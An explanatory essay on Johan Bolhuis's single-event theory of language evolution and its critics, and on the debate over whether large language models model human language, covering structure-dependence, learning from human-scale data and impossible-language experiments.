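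The next premise comes from archaeology. Language leaves no fossils, so Bolhuis and his co-authors looked for objects that imply symbolic thought. They excluded stone tools because people can learn to make them by imitation. The earliest objects they accepted as undisputedly symbolic were pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old and engraved plaques about 80,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa. Anatomically modern humans had appeared around 200,000 years ago, so this evidence suggests that symbolic thought arose long after modern anatomy.

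They add that the capacity for language is the same in all human groups. A child from England who grew up in northern Alaska would readily learn Eskimo-Aleut. Human groups do differ in skin colour and in whether adults can digest milk, and one would expect similar differences in the capacity for language if it had gone on evolving. Finally, evolution can be fast, as with the beaks of Galápagos finches and the resistance of insects to pesticides. They infer from all this that language arose in "a single, rapid, emergent event".

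The premises support a weaker conclusion than this. The uniformity of the language faculty suggests that it was complete before human populations separated, and the beads suggest that symbolic thought existed by the time people made them. Both findings set a latest date, but neither shows when language began to evolve or how long that took. The absence of older beads is poor evidence that earlier people had no language.

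Lieberman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, rejected almost all of it in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* (2015). He argued that language is a means of communication that evolved over millions of years, and that speech is central to it. He wrote that the brain circuits that control movement also help people understand syntax, and that dancing is hierarchical too. Neanderthals buried their dead and made tools by methods that he thought nobody could teach without language. He also argued that Merge would need a vast store of innate knowledge, because languages differ in what they combine. English, for example, combines a definite article with a noun in *the cow*, but Chinese has no definite article.

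Bolhuis and his co-authors replied in 2015 that Lieberman had confused what language is for with how it works. They argued that Merge builds hierarchy in every language, whatever words it combines, and that the vocal tract cannot be essential because deaf children acquire sign as hearing children acquire speech. They also cited an experiment showing that people can pass on the technique for making Neanderthal tools without words. These are good answers, although the one about Merge doesn't explain how a child learns which combinations its own language allows.

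Lieberman's argument about choking is harder to dismiss. The low position of the human larynx makes choking more likely, and he argued that this trait would not have persisted unless people could already talk. The 2014 essay mentions the same risk but holds that language came too late to be the benefit that offset it. That depends on the late date, which is in dispute, and the 2015 reply names no other benefit.

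### *Why Only Us* and the single mutation

The best-known version of this history is *Why Only Us* (2016), a book Berwick and Chomsky wrote without Bolhuis. He co-wrote three papers with them, from 2013, 2014 and 2017, that Martins and Boeckx list as defending the same idea. The 2014 essay describes a single event. The book is more specific and attributes merge to a small rewiring of the brain, which Martins and Boeckx take to mean a single genetic mutation.

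Martins and Boeckx quote the book's statement that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield" and call the inference a fallacy. A description of what a system computes does not show how brains carry it out or how many genetic changes that took. Half-counting and half-walking on two legs are also hard to imagine, but nobody concludes that counting or walking upright came from one mutation. They sketch two stages to show that merge need not have evolved all at once. Joining two separate items, as in {the, book}, might have come first, and joining a structure to one of its own parts, as with *what*, might have come later. They associate the first with nested dependencies and the second with crossed ones, which require more memory.

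In *All or nothing* (2019), Berwick and Chomsky rejected the two stages. The ranking of grammars that Martins and Boeckx used applies to ordered strings of symbols, but merge produces unordered sets. Forming even a simple question such as "where are you going" joins a structure to its own parts and yields nested dependencies, which contradicts the proposed division. Each stage would also be more complicated than merge, because it would need an extra condition on which items may combine.

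This refutes the two-stage proposal. But Berwick and Chomsky also agreed that an operation's formal simplicity does not determine how many steps it took to evolve, and said they had never argued otherwise. Their remaining argument was that a single step is the simplest hypothesis and that nobody has given a reason to prefer another. That makes a single step a reasonable starting assumption, but it is not evidence that the operation evolved that way.

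The book also argued that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. In 2020, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, including Boeckx, tested this argument with a mathematical model in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and a small population, and multiplied the probability that a mutation of a given benefit occurs by the probability that it then spreads to everyone.

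They expressed the benefit as *s*, where carriers leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others. A larger benefit makes a mutation more likely to spread. In their formula, a single new mutation with *s* = 1, which doubles the number of offspring, has about a 49% chance of taking over the population, against about 9% for *s* = 0.1. But large benefits are so rare that the better chance of spreading doesn't come close to compensating. In the model, the probability that a helpful mutation has a benefit of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*), which is about 5% for *s* = 0.1 and about one in ten trillion for *s* = 1.

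De Boer and colleagues simulated mutations accumulating until their total benefit reached 1. This usually took fairly few mutations, and in almost every run at least one had a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4. Several mutations could spread at the same time, so the short window was not an obstacle.

The exact odds are not very reliable. The figure of 30 comes from a small set of data on viruses, and nobody knows how well it applies to human brains, although the researchers chose a value that favoured large mutations. The model also adds up the benefits of mutations without including what each one does. It therefore counters the argument that there was time for only one mutation, but it cannot show that an ancestor with only part of the machinery for merge would have benefited from it.

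## How did this work lead to his 2024 letter on AI, and what have critics replied?

Large language models learn from writing alone and still produce good sentences, which is awkward for the view that language is a system in the mind that speech and writing merely externalise. Bolhuis, Crain, Fong and Moro responded on 21 March 2024 with a one-page letter to *Nature*, also known as *Three reasons why AI doesn't model human language* (2024).

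The letter acknowledges that LLMs are successful but denies that they model human language. Mind Matters' *Language experts* reports the letter's three reasons. The first is that LLMs are "probabilistic models of externalized language data", whereas human language generates an unlimited number of hierarchically structured expressions. The second is that infants acquire language without massive amounts of data, and the third is that LLMs learn impossible languages just as well as real ones. The letter cites an earlier paper for each reason. Bolhuis co-wrote the first two papers, and Moro wrote the third with Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa in 2023.

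In the 2024 letter, Bolhuis and his co-authors denied only that AI models work as people do. In their 2025 commentary, they went further and called the models useless for linguistics. But linguists might still learn something from a model that used language well without working as people do.

### From learning theory to chatbots

Bolhuis's letter grew out of an older dispute in psychology. Behaviourists described learning as a change in behaviour caused by reinforcement. From the middle of the twentieth century, their critics explained such changes by computations on mental representations. In *Language and learning*, Bolhuis, Crain and Roberts (2023) argued that research on learning has almost completely adopted the critics' view, while research on language is slipping back into "a kind of neo-behaviourism", by which they meant the idea that people learn language solely by observing external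 events. Songbirds show why researchers who study animal learning gave up behaviourism. A sparrow can remember a song for months before singing it, so it knows something that its behaviour does not reveal.

Two months after the letter, Bolhuis combined his two subjects in a talk in the Cambridge psychology department, *The Cognitive Biology of Language*. He wrote in the abstract that natural language "has no parallels either in animal or artificial intelligence" (Bolhuis, 2024). For animals, he can point to the lack of syntax, but LLMs do produce sentences with nested clauses, so for them he has to argue that the mechanism behind the sentences is different.

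Bolhuis had long insisted that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, apply the same principle to LLMs, using Tinbergen's four questions. They conclude that the models' behaviour superficially resembles that of people but is produced by different mechanisms. Children learn by interacting with others through several senses, while LLMs take in vastly more data, most of it text. This argument doesn't depend on merge or on any innate grammar, so a reader can accept it without accepting Bolhuis's theory of language.

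### Structures and strings

The letter's point about structure comes from *Structures, Not Strings* (2015), which Bolhuis and Chomsky wrote with Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues. One of its examples is the word *anybody*, which needs a negative word such as *not*. "The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is grammatical, but "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody" is ungrammatical, even though *not* comes before *anybody* in both. In the second sentence, *not* is inside the clause that describes the book. Like the rule for pronouns, this rule depends on how words are grouped rather than on their order.

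Another example has become a test case for LLMs. English speakers can ask "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" but not "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?". Everaert and his colleagues used this pair to show that grammar can hinder communication. They wrote that statistical methods applied to unanalysed data "fail to distinguish these cases properly". They illustrated such methods with Google Translate, which in June 2015 translated the French for "the apple eats the boy" as "the boy eats the apple" because the second sentence was more probable.

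The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald think later models have made this argument outdated. Their 2026 paper, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, cites the pair about cars and mechanics as an example of something generative linguists expected statistics would never achieve.

A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one if the grammatical one uses rarer words. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired". To test a model's grammar, researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with *is*. GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular one. People score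 85% on this task.

Memorised phrases cannot explain all such results. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb, so the text fitted equally well with a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences where the two rules require different verbs, the models preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", as people do. In an earlier experiment on forming questions, networks had learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja's group used the same data but changed what the network had to predict, and it learned the hierarchical rule, which is based on sentence structure. The outcome therefore depends on the training task as well as on the text.

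Agreement differs from the question about cars, where the listener has to connect *how many cars* with an empty position after *fixed*, which linguists call a gap. Futrell and Mahowald cite a series of studies since 2018 in which networks tracked such connections. In one from 2025, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald altered a model's internal activity and found that it uses some of the same mechanisms for several English constructions with gaps. This is good evidence that models represent gaps in general. But the 2015 pair depends on a narrower restriction, that the gap may be the object of *fixed* but not its subject, and a model could track gaps well without learning this. Other researchers, including Nur Lan and colleagues, deny that the models have learned the key properties of syntax.

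In their 2025 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bolhuis and colleagues made a general argument about LLMs instead of contesting these experiments one by one. They placed LLMs in the same family as Andrey Markov's 1913 model, which was based on counts of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They wrote that such models analyse "flattened" strings and do not form the structures that determine meaning.

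In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their April reply to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman". They accept that LLMs are probabilistic and learn from strings, but deny that this limits them to representing strings. Children learn from a stream of sound and end up with more than patterns of sound. Probability is also compatible with hierarchy, since linguists have long used grammars that build nested phrases and assign each one a probability.

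The reply is correct on this point, because the data a system learns from does not determine what structure it builds internally. Bolhuis has good reason to agree, having spent years searching birds' brains for traces of what they had learned. Researchers can test what a model has built by experimenting on its internal workings, and they have found hierarchical structure there. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do. Bolhuis may therefore still be right that the models work differently from people, but he cannot prove it from the fact that they are probabilistic.

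### How much input a learner needs

The letter's second reason rests on *The growth of language* (2017), which Bolhuis also co-wrote, with Yang, Crain and others. They argued that children use hierarchical structures from the earliest stages, guided by innate principles of language. But they also found that children's progress depends on how often they hear specific patterns, which suggested to them that children use probabilistic learning too. The letter draws a sharper contrast between probabilistic machines and generative humans than the paper does.

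The largest models train on something like 30 trillion words, about 300,000 times the 100 million or so that a person hears while growing up. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models need far more text than children and learn in a different order. According to the commentary, children also pass through stages in which they use structures that adults around them never use, and nothing similar happens in an LLM.

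Since 2023, researchers have trained models on 100 million words or fewer, partly through a competition called BabyLM. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Mahowald trained models on a corpus of about this size after removing every phrase of the type "a beautiful five days". The models still learned this unusual pattern better than scrambled versions of it, probably by generalising from related phrases such as "a few days". So a model trained on a human-scale amount of language can learn a rare construction that is absent from its training data. This weakens the argument that a learner must have innate grammar to go beyond its input. Overall, though, models trained on this little text still perform worse than people, and they learn from writing, which two-year-olds cannot read.

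If innate grammar lets children learn so fast, building grammar into a model should close much of the gap between models and children. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and Futrell and Mahowald report that the models became somewhat more efficient but remained far behind children. This counts against grammar as the main thing models lack, although a defender of Bolhuis could answer that nobody has yet built in the right principles. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that models may lack other things, such as richer information about the world people talk about. No model yet, with or without innate grammar, learns as much as a child does from the same experience.

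Bolhuis and his colleagues also compare energy use. They cite a report that xAI's computing centre in Memphis needed 70 megawatts to run 100,000 processors, against about 20 watts for a human brain. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists often train small models on a laptop or a single modest processor, using about 36 cents' worth of electricity. The Memphis comparison therefore has little relevance to the models in these experiments, and energy use would be weak evidence about grammar in any case. Bolhuis and his colleagues call the power requirements "quite staggering", but use them only to contrast machines with brains. Bolhuis takes no position on the dangers of AI or how to regulate it in either the commentary or the abstract of his talk.

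### Can people and models learn impossible languages?

An impossible language breaks principles that all human languages are thought to share. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Moro and colleagues scanned the brains of German speakers as they learned real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that used the same vocabulary. The invented rules relied on word positions, for example by always putting the negative word after the third word of a sentence. Real languages never count words this way. Activity in Broca's area increased as people learned the real rules, but not the invented ones.

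Bolhuis and his colleagues take this as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. The experiment therefore suggests that people learn the two kinds of rules by different means, not that they cannot learn the impossible ones. The participants were also adults. The commentary supports the stronger claim, that children cannot acquire patterns based on word order, with arguments that Chomsky has made since the 1970s. An experiment on LLMs comparable to Musso's would test whether a model also uses different internal mechanisms for the two kinds of rules. Most experiments have instead measured how fast or how well LLMs learn.

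In 2024 Julie Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and others trained GPT-2 on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words of each sentence by a fixed but very complicated rule. Another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens (words or pieces of words) away from the verb. The model learned real English faster than every altered version. Futrell and Mahowald think this refutes the claim in the 2024 letter.

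Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. The hardest version was a random shuffle, which left no word order to learn. The other hard version used a different shuffle for each sentence length, so the model in effect had to learn many languages at once. It learned several of the remaining versions almost as easily as English. They argue that any learner will do badly on sufficiently disordered data, so we learn little from those failures, but that the model's success on impossible languages shows it lacks human biases.

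The two sides mostly agree on the facts. The model learned English best every time, but often by a small margin. This contradicts the letter's claim that LLMs learn impossible languages just as well, at least for this model and these languages, but it does not show that the model prefers the kind of rules that people prefer. Futrell and Mahowald trace much of the difference to "information locality", the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together, as *brown* and *box* do in *big brown box*. Many of the altered versions pulled such words apart. Locality depends on distance along the string, so a preference for it does not amount to a preference for hierarchy. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues never compared their impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, the comparison needed to test Bolhuis's argument.

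In other experiments, Xiaoliang Luo, Michael Ramscar and Bradley Love trained models on scientific writing that ran either forwards or backwards, and both kinds did equally well on a test of neuroscience knowledge. Bolhuis and his colleagues cite this as evidence that LLMs cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because reversing a sentence word by word reverses the words within each phrase but keeps the phrase together, so a learner that relied on hierarchy could still find it. A perfect predictor would also find a text exactly as predictable in either direction. The result does show that the models do not much need words to be in the order people speak them.

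Imry Ziv and colleagues extended the tests to several languages in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and found no single boundary that separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones. The model predicted each real language about as well as its impossible variants, and often predicted the variants better. This is the best evidence for Bolhuis's side, because it suggests that the result for English does not hold for languages in general.

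*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (February 2026) points the other way. In it, a small GPT-2 model reached a final loss, or prediction error, of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version in which negation followed an odd-or-even rule, and 1.81 on a reversed version. These differences are large, but they come from one training run per language, so nobody can tell how much the losses would vary between runs. The figure for reversed text also conflicts with the earlier finding that models handle both directions equally well. The result is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment and explains the conflict.

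### What linguists could learn from a model

Bolhuis claims that LLMs learn many languages that children could not. He and his colleagues conclude that the models are "uninformative" about how children acquire language, and that an LLM "in its current probabilistic form" can never become a model of it. If the claim is right, their conclusion follows on the assumption that a model is useful only when it is a correct theory of the human mind.

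Kallini and Potts (2025) propose a more modest use of language models in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. Researchers can train a network on an impossible language, which they may not do with a child. Kallini and Potts suggest changing the network's design until it separates possible from impossible languages better, and then asking which change helped. For example, many current models have near-perfect memory for long stretches of text. If a model with a poorer memory learned in a more human way, limits on human memory might help explain why languages are as they are. The model's mistakes would be as useful as its successes. The method needs an argument connecting each part of the model to something in people, and Kallini and Potts admit that finding informative connections is the real challenge.

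Futrell and Mahowald are more hopeful. They argue that a very hard problem has few solutions, so brains and networks that solve it will probably converge on similar ones. They cite vision as a precedent, because engineers who trained networks to recognise objects found that successive layers resembled successive stages of the primate visual system. They acknowledge that the evidence for language is less clear. The linguist Philip Resnik replied that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins do it by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answered that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from studying a shark, because it would lead them to question what catching prey requires.

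Bolhuis's own research supports both sides. His distinction between function and mechanism is a reason not to expect networks and brains to converge. But he also learned about the human capacity for language by studying birds that lack it. His chicks had the kind of bias that Futrell and Mahowald propose for language learners. They preferred objects with a head and neck but could still imprint on a red box. A learner can evidently have a useful bias and be able to learn other things, so a model that learns an impossible language may still have a bias worth studying.
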